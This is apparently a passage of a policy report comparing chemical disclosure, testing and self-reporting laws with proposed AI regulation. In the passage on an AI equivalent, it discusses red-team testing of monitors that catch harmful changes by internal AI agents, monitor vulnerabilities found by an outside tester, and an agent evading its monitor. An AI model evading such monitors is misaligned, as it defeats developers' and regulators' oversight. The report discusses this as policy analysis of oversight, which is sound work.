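The costs are also uncertain. By 2017, private enforcers had sent more than 22,000 notices of intent to sue, and the law had led to more than 5,000 lawsuits. A handbook on the law estimates that private actions had affected 47,000 businesses, which had spent perhaps $1 billion on compliance. That would be about $21,000 each, but Polsky and Schwarzman point out that the handbook gives no source for the total. Enforcement has continued at a high rate, with more than 2,600 private notices by mid-2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's survey *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026).

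Private enforcers favor chemicals that are cheap to test for. Bureau Veritas' *CA Proposition 65* (2025), a testing company's summary for the third quarter of that year, lists 297 settlements and judgments over lead and one over hexavalent chromium. Polsky says enforcers concentrate on the few chemicals that are easiest to test for, so some kinds of product attract far too many cases while others escape enforcement.

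Some settlements do nothing for the public. The California Assembly's *AB 2577* (2026), an analysis of a bill to tighten judicial review, describes a 2024 settlement with the tinned-fish company Bumble Bee Foods. The court approved it over the attorney general's objection that it let exposure to mercury rise without requiring a warning. The bill would require every settlement over a missing warning to either reduce the exposure or provide the warning.

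### Warnings that nobody reads

Cancer warnings in parking garages have become a standard joke about Proposition 65. Polsky traces such signs to a 1988 regulation that businesses, which wanted one text for every situation, negotiated with OEHHA's predecessor. The regulation protected them from lawsuits if they used a generic warning that did not name the chemical or explain how to avoid it.

A simple comparison helps to explain both the glut of warnings and the efforts that some companies make to avoid them. Let *W* be what a warning costs a business, including lost sales. Let *E* be what it costs to produce the evidence for a threshold and keep exposures below it. The business has a reason to produce the evidence only if

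*E* < *W*.

For the garage, the cost of warning (*W*) is the price of a sign, because few drivers will go elsewhere. For a company that sells children's jewellery, *W* could be most of its sales. Edward Weil, a former public enforcer quoted by Polsky and Schwarzman, says that costume jewellery companies remove lead from their products rather than warn about it. Proposition 65 is therefore a penalty default for the jeweller but little more than a rule about signs for the garage. The generic warning text reduced *W* for all businesses.

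Since 2018, the standard product warning has had to name at least one listed chemical and give a website address for more information. Better wording helps people who read warnings, but it gives a garage owner no more reason to measure the fumes. When a 2018 case threatened to put cancer warnings on coffee, the public mostly laughed, and the state later exempted coffee by regulation.

American courts have also begun to limit these warnings under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people speak. A federal court permanently barred enforcement of the warning requirement for acrylamide in food. According to the National Law Review, the court found that scientists disagree about the risk and that the state could not make businesses give warnings based on disputed science. California appealed in June 2025. A year later, Greenberg Traurig reports, the attorney general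 agreed to a judgment in favour of an industry group that had sued in a similar case about an ingredient in cosmetics. These cases shift part of the burden of scientific uncertainty, which Proposition 65 places on businesses, back to the state.

Listing one chemical can also encourage companies to use another. California listed bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics and can linings, as a reproductive toxicant. LexBlog's *2025 California Proposition 65 Trends* (2026) reports that nearly a fifth of the notices in 2025 concerned bisphenol S, a close chemical relative of BPA for which companies could be penalized only from the end of 2024. Polsky and Schwarzman acknowledge that the law rewards companies for switching to an unlisted chemical whether or not it is safer.

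### The Toxics Release Inventory

After the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in the same year that California passed Proposition 65. Companies that handle large quantities of listed chemicals must report how much they release each year, and the EPA publishes the figures. The reports don't show how toxic the releases were. The EPA estimated in 2002 that each report cost a company about $1,100. The amount a company reports doesn't change what the program requires of it, so any pressure to pollute less has to come from investors, customers or neighbours.

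At first this pressure seemed to work. *The Law and Economics of Environmental Information as Regulation* (Case, 2001) reviews the early studies. James Hamilton found that 436 companies lost an average of $4.1 million each in stock market value on 19 June 1989, the day the EPA first released the data. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose shares fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. The EPA reported that total releases fell by 44% after disclosure began, and by 58% between 1988 and 2005.

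Later studies cast doubt on these reductions. Annie Brett concludes in *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* (*California Law Review*, 2024) that they were largely "paper changes". Early checks found that actual releases could be up to 2.5 times the reported figures. The falls in share prices were also brief. Madhu Khanna, Wilma Quimio and Dora Bojilova found that chemical companies largely offset their on-site reductions by sending more waste elsewhere.

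Brett's conclusion that the Inventory had no durable effect on environmental performance may be slightly overstated. According to Case, much of the transferred waste in the Khanna study went to recycling and energy recovery plants, which the researchers thought was probably a net benefit. Even so, that is a much smaller achievement than a 58% cut in pollution.

Brett argues that disclosure changes behaviour when it has legal consequences. Proposition 65 fits this pattern, since consumers mostly ignored the warnings and companies reformulated anyway. However, some of the best evidence for Proposition 65 depends on the Inventory. Roe used Inventory data to compare California with the whole country and found that reported releases fell faster in California only for chemicals on the state's list. This makes it less likely that California was just getting cleaner overall. But if companies can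 lower their reported releases without lowering their actual ones, those in California had an extra reason to do so for the listed chemicals.

### What an AI equivalent would need

An AI version of Proposition 65 would need a default that developers dislike enough to produce evidence to escape it. A warning label wouldn't give them that incentive. The leaders of several AI companies already say publicly that the technology could be catastrophic, and repeating this in the terms of service would be about as little trouble for them as posting a warning sign is for a garage. A required warning might also violate the First Amendment, since experts disagree about the risks. A default that restricts developers' conduct would probably be easier to defend in court.

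Banning every frontier model until its developer proves it safe would be costly, but developers might not believe that a government would enforce the ban against companies it depends on. The EPA's threat to take over state air plans has a similar weakness. The landfill ban was more credible because it would take effect automatically if the EPA did nothing.

A narrower default might be both burdensome and credible. Suppose a law required a human to approve every change that a developer's internal AI agents make to its training systems, unless the developer showed that its monitoring software catches at least 99% of harmful changes. Human approval would slow the company without shutting it down, so a regulator could plausibly insist on it.

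Evidence could also meet this threshold. Testers would plant harmful changes and count how many the software missed. If it catches all *n* of them, and the attempts are independent, the developer can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below *m* when

(1 − *m*)^*n* ≤ 0.05.

For a miss rate of 1%, *n* is 299, which a determined team could manage. For a rate of one in 100,000, the figure Proposition 65 uses for cancer, *n* is about 300,000. Toxicologists avoid testing on that scale by giving animals large doses and using the results to estimate the effects of small ones. AI researchers have no accepted method for a similar extrapolation.

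The 299 attempts would also have to resemble what a real agent might try. Requiring an outside tester would be sensible, because a developer that wrote its own test could pass it and still be exposed to attacks it had not thought of. METR's researcher, for example, found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitors that the company did not know about.

Setting a threshold for a model's overall danger would be much harder, given how little the saturated tests of Claude Opus 4.6 could measure. If no available evidence can meet a threshold, the default is in effect a mandatory rule, and companies have no reason to produce evidence. Vague approval criteria can have a similar effect, as the early neglect of the habitat permits suggests. Lawmakers would therefore have to specify in advance which tests count.

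Someone would also have to catch developers that ignored the default. Anyone can buy a mug in California and send it to a laboratory, but private enforcers cannot buy a model that a company keeps internal, so inspectors or employees would have to detect those violations.

OEHHA could often rely on published toxicity studies. A regulator setting thresholds for AI would need many tests that nobody has run, and would have to decide who should run them. Legislators have had to settle that question directly in chemical testing laws.

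## Chemical testing laws in the United States and Europe: revealing knowledge and producing it

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) put the burden of missing data on industrial chemicals mainly on the EPA, while the European Union's REACH regulation of 2006 puts it on companies. Under TSCA, a company could sell an untested chemical unless the EPA established a reason to test it. REACH prohibits a company from selling a chemical until it has supplied data on it.

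### TSCA and REACH

The EPA's first inventory of chemicals already in use listed about 62,000, and companies could go on selling them without testing them first. To require tests on one, the EPA had to issue a regulation and find that the existing data were inadequate. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that large quantities were reaching people or the environment. An official who suspected that a solvent damaged nerves therefore needed some evidence of harm or widespread exposure to get the study that would settle the question. AI regulators can face the same circular problem.

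A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days in advance and hand over the safety data it had, but it did not have to generate new data. TSCA also requires companies to tell the EPA promptly if they learn that a chemical presents a substantial risk, but a company that ran no tests had little to disclose.

Wagner's *Commons Ignorance* (2004) collects estimates of how much safety data on chemicals was missing. As of 1984, more than 38,000 substances, or 80% of the toxic substances in commerce, had not been tested for toxicity. In 1997 and 1998, three organisations estimated what share of the highest-volume chemicals lacked basic safety data. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, estimated 71%, and the EPA estimated about half. The chemical industry's trade association found insufficient data for 33 of the 100 chemicals it sampled.

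More data existed on pesticides, because their makers had to run prescribed tests to get or keep them on the market. Even so, 38% of pesticides had no toxicity data in 1984. Wagner notes that the gaps were especially large for products already on sale when Congress passed the licensing laws.

Since Congress amended TSCA in 2016, the EPA has been able to order tests without first finding that a chemical may be risky, if it needs the data to review a new chemical or evaluate an existing one. It must also reach a decision on each new chemical before production starts and work through the existing ones in order of priority. These changes removed much of the circularity of needing evidence of risk to order tests for risk. But the United States still doesn't require a minimum set of data for every chemical, so the EPA has to decide what to ask for in each case.

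REACH has such a minimum. Under its principle of "no data, no market", a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of any substance a year must register it by sending a dossier to the European Chemicals Agency. The larger the quantity, the more tests the dossier has to cover. By the last of the main registration deadlines, in 2018, companies had filed almost 90,000 registrations for more than 21,000 substances, including old ones that American companies could have kept selling without data.

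Many of those dossiers were poor. The agency checks whether each dossier is complete when it arrives but does not judge the quality of the science. It later examines some dossiers more closely and has found information missing in most of them, though that proportion probably overstates the problem because the agency tends to pick dossiers that look weak. For years it had to examine only 5% of dossiers, until the EU raised the share to 20% in 2020. A company could therefore reach the market with a weak dossier, and there was a good chance that nobody would read it carefully for years.

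### Why companies prefer not to know

Companies do plenty of research when they can profit from the results, such as a new drug they can sell. But a company that investigates whether its solvent causes cancer may produce the evidence for a fine, a new restriction or a lawsuit. If the study also teaches scientists something general about solvents, competitors can use that knowledge for free. Wagner concludes that companies would much rather stay ignorant of the harm they may be doing.

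She argues that environmental law strengthens this preference, because the EPA usually needs evidence before it can act. If outside scientists produce that evidence, the company may pay for research to discredit it. The company can also use trade secret claims, confidential settlements and nondisclosure contracts to keep what it knows secret.

The US law on contaminated land, known as Superfund, can encourage some people to test for contamination and discourage others. Buyers who make "all appropriate inquiries" into possible contamination can get immunity from liability, and this safe harbour gives them a reason to have the soil tested. Current owners who suspect serious contamination have no such protection. Wagner suggests that some may keep the land and leave it untested, hoping that nobody discovers the problem.

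Strategic ignorance is only one explanation for the missing data. Wagner accepts that natural systems are complicated, and toxicologists at the time were still struggling to develop tests for many effects on hormones and the nervous system. Public money was also short. In 1999 the EPA's research budget was about $500 million, while the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, had about $13 billion. But scientific difficulty is a weak explanation for the gaps estimated in 1997 and 1998, which were mostly in basic screening data that scientists already knew how to collect, on chemicals that companies were selling in huge volumes.

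Courts have sometimes dealt with a similar problem by shifting the burden of proof. In a 1948 California case, pellets from a hunter's gun injured a man's eye. The court required the hunters he sued to prove they had not caused the injury, partly because they knew more about what had happened. REACH applies the same reasoning to chemicals, since the manufacturer knows the product best and profits from selling it.

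### A worked example

Suppose a company develops a new coating. The coating will earn the company 90 if it is sold untested. If a test shows that it is safe, it will earn 100, because cautious customers will buy it too. If a test shows that it is hazardous, it will earn only 20, from the few customers who can handle it safely. The coating has a 0.2 chance of being hazardous. A test costs 3 and is always accurate.

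If the company is free to hide bad news, it will publish a good result and keep quiet about a bad one, selling the coating as if nobody had tested it. Its expected profit from testing is

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 − 3 = 95.

This is more than 90, so it tests. If the law requires it to disclose whatever it finds, testing brings

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 − 3 = 81.

This is less than 90, so it does not test, and the duty to disclose produces no disclosures at all.

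Under both rules, the company has a 0.8 chance of gaining 10 from good news, which is worth 8 on average, more than the test costs. The duty to disclose adds a 0.2 chance of losing 70, an average loss of 14.

Suppose the law also imposes a charge of 15 for selling an untested product. The company would then earn 75 if it stayed ignorant and still earn 81 if it tested, so it tests and the public learns the result. Any charge above 9 would have this effect.

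The charge does not work properly without the duty to disclose. If the company could keep its results secret, it would still test, but after a bad result it would pay the charge and sell the coating as untested. It would earn 75 that way, compared with 20 if it admitted the hazard.

| Rule | Profit from testing | Profit from not testing | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company may hide results | 95 | 90 | Good news only |
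| Company must disclose results | 81 | 90 | Nothing |
| Must disclose, and pays 15 if untested | 81 | 75 | Good and bad news |
| May hide results, and pays 15 if untested | 92 | 75 | Good news only |

TSCA before 2016 was close to the second row for many chemicals, and REACH is a stricter version of the third. Under REACH, an untested product earns nothing, so this company would test even if the test cost 80. Banning untested products can also push products that earn little off the market. A coating that earned a fortieth as much would bring in an average of 2.1 after testing, less than the test's cost of 3, so the company would withdraw it. REACH reduces this problem by requiring less data on substances that companies make in small quantities.

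Whether the test is worth running depends on what people do with the result, which none of these figures shows. If a warning would prevent 50 of harm to workers and neighbours whenever the coating was hazardous, the test would be worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 to them, well above its cost of 3. If nobody could act on the warning, the charge would only make the company spend money.

### What happens when buyers notice the silence

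The example assumes that buyers pay 90 for an untested coating, whatever the law is and however many companies are hiding bad results. If a safe coating is worth 100 to them and a hazardous one 20, an untested one is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84 on average, so buyers who pay 90 are overestimating its safety.

Suppose instead that buyers work out these averages, that many companies sell such coatings, and that buyers cannot see which of them have run tests. Disclosure is voluntary. If no company tested, silence would earn 84, but a company that secretly tested could expect

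0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 84 − 3 = 93.8.

Companies therefore start testing. Those with good results publish them, so a larger share of the coatings without published results are hazardous, and buyers pay less for them. Eventually every company tests, and buyers know that any coating without a published result is hazardous and pay 20 for it. This process, called unravelling, reveals all the information without any duty to disclose.

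A duty to disclose would stop this process. If companies obey the law, buyers know that a company that discloses nothing has not tested, so they pay 84 for its coating. Testing still brings only 81, so nobody tests. But buyers' inferences lower the charge needed to restore testing, which now only has to exceed 3.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study a more realistic market in which testing costs some firms more than others. Some firms are silent because they do not know their products' risks, and buyers cannot tell them from firms that are hiding risks. Buyers pay less when a firm is silent, but unravelling stops before every firm discloses.

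The coating example can show this too. Suppose that half of 100 companies can test for 3 and the other half would have to pay 50. The first 50 test, 40 of them publish good news, and ten keep quiet about a hazard. The other 50 stay untested. Buyers now face 60 silent companies, whose coatings are worth

(50 × 84 + 10 × 20) / 60 ≈ 73

on average. The ten with hazardous coatings earn 73 instead of 20 by hiding among the untested. Each untested company loses about 11, because buyers suspect it of knowing more than it does.

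This outcome depends on buyers not seeing which companies have tested. If they could, they would infer a bad result when a company that had tested stayed silent. Testing would then be worth 81 and not testing 84, the same as under a duty to disclose, so the companies would not test.

Many buyers of chemicals have little reason to draw these inferences, because the harm falls on other people. A factory that buys a solvent may care about its price and how well it removes grease, while the people who drink from the local well care about the solvent's toxicity. In that case, treating the price of silence as fixed is a fair approximation, and the law has to supply the pressure to test.

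### When secrecy leads to more testing

*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994) seems to contradict the worked example. In Shavell's model, requiring sellers to disclose what they know is desirable, and voluntary disclosure leads people to acquire too much information. Sellers have more reason to test a product if they can keep the results secret, partly because they can sell a bad product to an unsuspecting buyer. The seller's gain from such a sale is the buyer's loss, so it is a poor reason for society to spend money on tests.

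Buyers, however, may need the freedom to keep silent. An oil company would have little reason to survey farmland before making an offer if it had to tell the farmer about any oil it found. AI developers and chemical companies are in the position of Shavell's sellers, so they cannot use the oil company's argument for secrecy.

Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information firms have, but voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test. Some of those firms find and publish good news that customers would otherwise never have heard, and that gain can outweigh the harm from hidden bad news.

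Their result differs from Shavell's earlier one largely because of how much of a test's value the seller can capture. In the 1994 model the seller has all the bargaining power and keeps the whole gain. In the later model a firm sets one price for many customers, and some of the benefit goes to them. Suppose that demand is a straight line and that the price has to fall by *b* to sell one more unit. Let Var(*h*) be the variance of the harm *h* that a unit might cause, a measure of how uncertain that harm is. Under a duty to disclose, Polinsky and Shavell's formulas for the value of information reduce to

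value to society = Var(*h*) / 2*b*,

value to the firm = Var(*h*) / 4*b*.

The firm therefore tests too little, because it won't run a test that costs more than half of what the test is worth. Unlike the company in the worked example, it has some reason to test even when it must disclose the results, because it can adjust its price to what it learns. Being free to hide bad results gives it more reason to test, much as a subsidy would, but at the expense of customers who buy hazardous products.

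Both papers assume that before any test the seller knows no more than the buyer. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, drop this assumption. Their example is a homeowner who has lived in a house for ten years and suspects there is water under the foundations. A surveyor could find out, and whoever owned the house could then repair it. Under a duty to disclose, owners with strong suspicions avoid the surveyor so that buyers will mistake their houses for better ones. Surveys are instead done where they are least useful, for owners with little to fear who want to prove their houses are sound.

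This is worrying for chemicals and AI, where the company often suspects a problem long before it has a formal result. In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, mandatory disclosure is still better than voluntary disclosure, though voluntary disclosure can be better when testing costs vary or when owners can make repairs before they sell. They also suggest requiring disclosure only after the contract is concluded. The owner would then have less to fear from the survey, and the buyer would still learn about the water in time to fix it.

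Polinsky and Shavell show that if a firm must fully compensate every victim, customers do not need to worry about the risk and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. The firm still benefits from knowing the risk, because it will pay for any accidents. Liability for chemicals is rarely that complete, since an illness may appear decades after exposure and have several possible causes. Friehe and Schulte, in *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, find that a firm may acquire too little information when it is not fully liable, and that it may also acquire too much, even under full liability.

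The same pair compared mandatory and voluntary disclosure again in a 2026 paper. According to Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), that paper studies how the two rules affect firms' decisions to test, considering observability, product liability and whether the risks of different products are correlated. The coating example suggests why observability matters, since the companies had a reason to test only if nobody could see them testing.

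Heavier damages for withholding information can reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who may have to compensate the buyer for hiding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as either the damages or the chance of getting caught rises. A likely reason is that buyers pay more to a silent seller if they expect compensation later. A fine paid to the state would not compensate buyers, so the result applies more to private damages than to regulatory penalties.

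There is less evidence from real markets. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration released 6 million reports of problems with medical devices that it had previously withheld. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%. Most of the fall came from companies reacting to news about their competitors' products, not from losing the ability to hide news about their own. The study measured innovation, not safety testing, so it cannot show which model is right.

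### When the regulator reacts to bad news

In most of these models, a company fears how buyers will react to a bad result, but it may fear the regulator more. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm the product might do. The regulator can act only once the product is on the market. It can fine the company if there is proof of harm, and it may be able to ban the product even without proof.

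If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown. Investigating can then only lead to a fine, so a company does not investigate. Chemical companies were in roughly this position under the original TSCA.

If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products whose harm is unknown. The company could avoid the ban by showing how harmful its product is. But in this model the regulator then imposes the largest possible fine, which takes all the profit, so the company again has no reason to investigate. To encourage investigation, the law has to limit the fine so that an honest company keeps some of its profit.

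REACH resembles this second case, except that a company that registers a hazardous substance can often go on selling it, with warnings and safety instructions, unless the EU restricts it. Companies therefore get some reward for submitting honest data.

The worked example gives an idea of how large the reward must be. With no charge for staying untested, a company that must disclose will test only if a product shown to be hazardous still earns more than 65, since

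0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 65 − 3 = 90.

Lawmakers could therefore encourage testing by treating companies leniently when tests find a hazard, instead of making them pay for not knowing the risks. But if a product can kill people, it would be hard to defend a rule that lets the company keep most of its profit after it finds the hazard.

Figueroa and colleagues have AI companies partly in mind. They mention that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on long-term risks, did not deliver it, and later disbanded the team. When a company like this runs a safety test, it gives up the product work that the same staff and chips could have done. In their model, a company in a winner-takes-all race investigates less than a monopolist would, although several competitors together may investigate more.

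### Writing a duty to test

Polinsky and Shavell observe that if governments could perfectly regulate how firms acquire information, governments should require firms to disclose what they have, because a firm that must test cannot respond to the disclosure requirement by testing less.

In practice regulators control testing imperfectly, and a manufacturer can obey the rules while knowing nothing about the dangers they omit. Polinsky and Shavell give two American examples. Bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but need not test them with a heavier rider or check how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test how a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes, but need not find out whether the smoke is poisonous.

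A company may also choose a test that is unlikely to find anything. Suppose the company in the worked example could run a cheaper test that costs 1 and misses half of all hazards, and that neither buyers nor the regulator can tell it from the proper one. The coating now has a 0.9 chance of passing, and the company expects

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 91.

The proper test brings 81. The charge for selling an untested product doesn't affect this choice, because either test avoids it. Companies that filed weak REACH dossiers had a similar incentive, although honest mistakes and scientific disagreements must explain some of the gaps. A duty to test therefore has to specify how thorough the test must be, and someone has to check the test before the company has made its money.

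Regulators of AI also need to find out whether a company has tested at all. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can sometimes discover what a firm knows, since it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. A required log of every evaluation, including unfinished ones, would make it easier to discover what an AI developer knows. Ding recommends that an oversight body or an outside evaluator hold such logs in confidence, so that it can compare them with what the developer published. But like mandatory disclosure, a log can discourage testing unless the developer has to run the evaluations anyway.

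Lawmakers who require disclosure should also require testing. A law that makes developers publish their evaluation results but lets them choose whether to evaluate, as TSCA did with chemicals, favours those that evaluate least. AI laws differ on whether they require assessments and whether a developer without results can still release its model. Laws that require tests should name the dangers the tests must cover, such as a model helping someone break into computer networks, and require developers to repeat the tests when the model changes substantially.

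## The EPA's Audit Policy and the Cruise robotaxi crash: reporting on oneself

Testing laws deal with dangers that a company may not know about. Once something has gone wrong, the company usually knows, and reporting it means confessing. The EPA's Audit Policy encourages companies to confess mainly by offering leniency, while US rules on automated-car crashes rely on penalties for leaving out information.

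### When confessing pays

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added confession to the standard economic model of law enforcement, in which people weigh a penalty against the chance of getting caught. Let *p* be the chance that the authorities catch a violator who stays silent, *s* the penalty they then impose, and *r* the penalty for a violator who reports. A violator who cares only about money reports when

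*r* ≤ *p* × *s*.

Suppose factories along a river sometimes spill solvent. The environmental agency can trace one spill in ten, and it fines the factory responsible $500,000. A factory that keeps quiet about a spill therefore expects to pay $50,000 on average. If the agency sets the fine for reported spills at $50,000 or slightly less, a factory gains nothing by keeping quiet, so every factory reports.

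Letting factories that confess pay a tenth of the full fine doesn't weaken their reason to prevent spills. A factory deciding whether to replace a worn valve expects a spill to cost it $50,000 with or without the discount. The agency also collects the same $10 million a year, from 200 factories instead of 20.

Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages of self-reporting. The agency doesn't have to track down violators who report themselves. If tracing a spill costs $40,000, this would save it $800,000 a year. Factories also face a smaller fine they know in advance instead of a small risk of a ruinous one. In this example, the agency also learns about 180 spills it would have missed, perhaps in time to clean them up.

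However, the agency can't save money by dismissing its investigators. If it could trace only one in 20 unreported spills, staying silent would cost a factory $25,000 on average, and no factory would pay $50,000 to confess.

Reporting can also bring costs that the agency does not control. Suppose neighbours sue whenever they learn about a spill, and the lawsuits cost the factory $30,000. Silence now has an expected cost of 0.1 × $530,000 = $53,000, so the fine for reporting can be at most $23,000. If the lawsuits cost $60,000, the expected cost of silence is $56,000, and the factory would not report even if the agency waived the fine.

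### What the Audit Policy offers

The EPA adopted its Audit Policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. A penalty under American environmental law generally has two parts, one based on the gravity of the violation and one that takes back what the company saved by breaking the law. According to the EPA, a company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays none of the gravity part, although the agency can still collect the savings. If the company meets every condition except that it didn't find the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme, the gravity part is reduced by 75%. The EPA also won't recommend prosecution of a company that discloses a crime and meets the applicable conditions.

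To qualify under the EPA's Audit Policy, a company must report a violation within 21 days of discovering it, correct it within 60 days in most cases, and prevent it from happening again. The 21 days begin when any employee or agent has reasonable grounds to think there may be a violation, so managers can't gain time by staying uninformed. The company must also report the violation before a regulator would probably have found it. Violations found through legally required monitoring don't qualify, and neither do repeat violations or those that caused serious harm.

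Several of these terms address strategic ignorance. The larger discount for systematic audits gives companies a reason to look for violations, and the EPA promises not to request audit reports routinely. Without that promise, a company might worry that its own audit would show investigators where to look.

The discount is worth much more for some violations than for others. Suppose one company saved $500 by not filing a form, and another saved $200,000 by not installing a filter. If both find the problem in an audit, the EPA still collects $500 from the first and $200,000 from the second.

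| | Unfiled form | Missing filter |
|---|---|---|
| Savings from the violation | $500 | $200,000 |
| Gravity part of the penalty | $13,500 | $100,000 |
| Cost if the EPA finds out | $14,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of confessing | $500 | $200,000 |
| Chance of getting caught above which confessing pays | 4% | 67% |

The company with the unfiled form should report itself even if the EPA would probably never notice. The company without a filter should do so only if it expects to get caught, and it has more reason to stay silent than the table shows, because reporting also means buying the filter. Without a systematic audit, the chance of detection at which reporting the unfiled form becomes worthwhile would rise from 4% to 28%.

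### What companies disclose

Companies mostly disclose paperwork violations. Between 1995 and 2020, more than 10,000 companies and other organisations disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities, according to the EPA (2021). More than half of the violations were failures to report under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, the law that created the Toxics Release Inventory.

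Stretesky's *Identifying Methods for Improving The Effectiveness of Audit Policies and Laws* compared 551 companies that had used the policy in the 1999 and 2000 fiscal years with 551 whose violations the EPA had discovered. Right-to-know violations made up 58% of the disclosed cases but only 8% of the discovered ones. The most common was failing to file a form summarising toxic releases. The average administrative fine for right-to-know violations was $13,874, and Stretesky suggests that companies found this excessive but saw little further liability in admitting to a missing form. Larger companies were also more likely to disclose violations, perhaps because they employ people who know about the policy.

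These disclosures have some value, since a missing form leaves a gap in the public record. But they don't show that the policy uncovers serious pollution. EHS Daily Advisor quotes an EPA statement that the agency had refused leniency because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times in those 25 years. Companies may have had few such violations to disclose, or they may not have disclosed them because they knew the violations were too serious to qualify.

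The many small disclosures also took up officials' time. When the EPA launched an online system in 2015 to process routine cases automatically, it said the volume of disclosures had strained its ability to resolve them promptly. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Additional Internal Controls Would Improve the EPA's System for Electronic Disclosure* (2022) found that the agency could not ensure that it was effectively screening disclosures for crimes or imminent hazards. An AI regulator that received hundreds of reports about trivial malfunctions could have the same trouble spotting a serious one.

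### Does the threat of inspection matter?

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, companies report their own violations because they might get caught. Stretesky found no evidence of this. After he adjusted for company size, region and other differences, neither inspections nor enforcement actions in the previous two years predicted whether a company had self-reported. He concluded that spending more on enforcement would do little to encourage self-reporting.

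The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. Every company in Stretesky's control group had been caught, and the EPA catches companies through inspections. If inspections made companies more likely to confess and also more likely to get caught, comparing the two groups could show no effect. The study also leaves out companies that broke the law, said nothing and were never caught, and these matter most to the theory.

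*Coerced Confessions* (2008), which Toffel wrote with the law professor Jodi Short, used broader data and found the opposite. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures. This fits the model better, although a recent inspection may also have alerted a facility to violations it had not noticed.

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators, meanwhile, shifted their attention to other companies. The improvement suggests that this was a reasonable use of inspectors' time.

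An earlier version of the study found strong evidence of fewer accidental toxic releases among facilities that already had clean records, but no such evidence among those with worse histories. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, also found that companies with poor records were less likely to keep their promises to police themselves, and concluded that self-regulation cannot replace deterrence. Self-reporting may therefore be a sign that a company was already well run, and may do little to reform a badly run one.

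*Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, by Innes and Guerrero, compared American states' laws on environmental audits. It found that limited protection for companies that reported themselves tended to reduce pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it. The river example shows why this could happen. If the fine for a reported spill fell from $50,000 to nothing, factories would still report every spill, but they would have less reason to replace their valves.

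The current EPA appears to be shifting away from adversarial enforcement and towards voluntary disclosure and help with compliance (D'Angelo and Green 2025, *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration*). If companies conclude that they are less likely to get caught, they will have less reason to disclose violations.

### Aviation: protection for people who report near misses

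On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all file reports with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it has learned.

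Reporting also gives a pilot some protection. Suppose a pilot accidentally strays from their assigned altitude and reports it to NASA within ten days. If the FAA hears about it from someone else, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. The mistake must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have committed another violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

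If a pilot had a one in five chance of getting caught and the usual penalty was a 30-day suspension, staying silent would lead to an average of six days' suspension. If they report, they only spend a few minutes filling out a form. This is more lenient than the best policy in Kaplow and Shavell's model, because a six-day suspension for reporting would be enough to get a report and would preserve deterrence. But often nobody else notices a near miss, and as the chance of getting caught approaches zero, so does the highest penalty a pilot would accept for reporting.

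Giving up some deterrence probably does little harm in this case. Pilots are on board the planes they fly, so they already have a strong reason to be careful, and the threat of suspension does little to prevent an honest mistake. An AI company that loses control of an agent may mostly harm other people, so giving the company the same protection would be harder to justify.

Anonymity would also be harder to arrange. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a useful description of an incident might easily reveal which developer was involved. NASA's system fits individual engineers better than their employers. An engineer who saw an agent evade its monitor could report this to an outside body in return for protection from dismissal, whether or not the company wanted to report it. NASA's system also can't measure how often incidents happen, because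 nobody knows how many near misses go unreported.

### The Cruise crash

In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standing general order requiring companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report crashes that meet certain criteria. The order also covers cars with driver assistance that can steer and control their speed while a human supervises. Unlike the Audit Policy, it makes reporting mandatory and does not reduce penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. The maximum penalty for a series of violations is more than $100 million.

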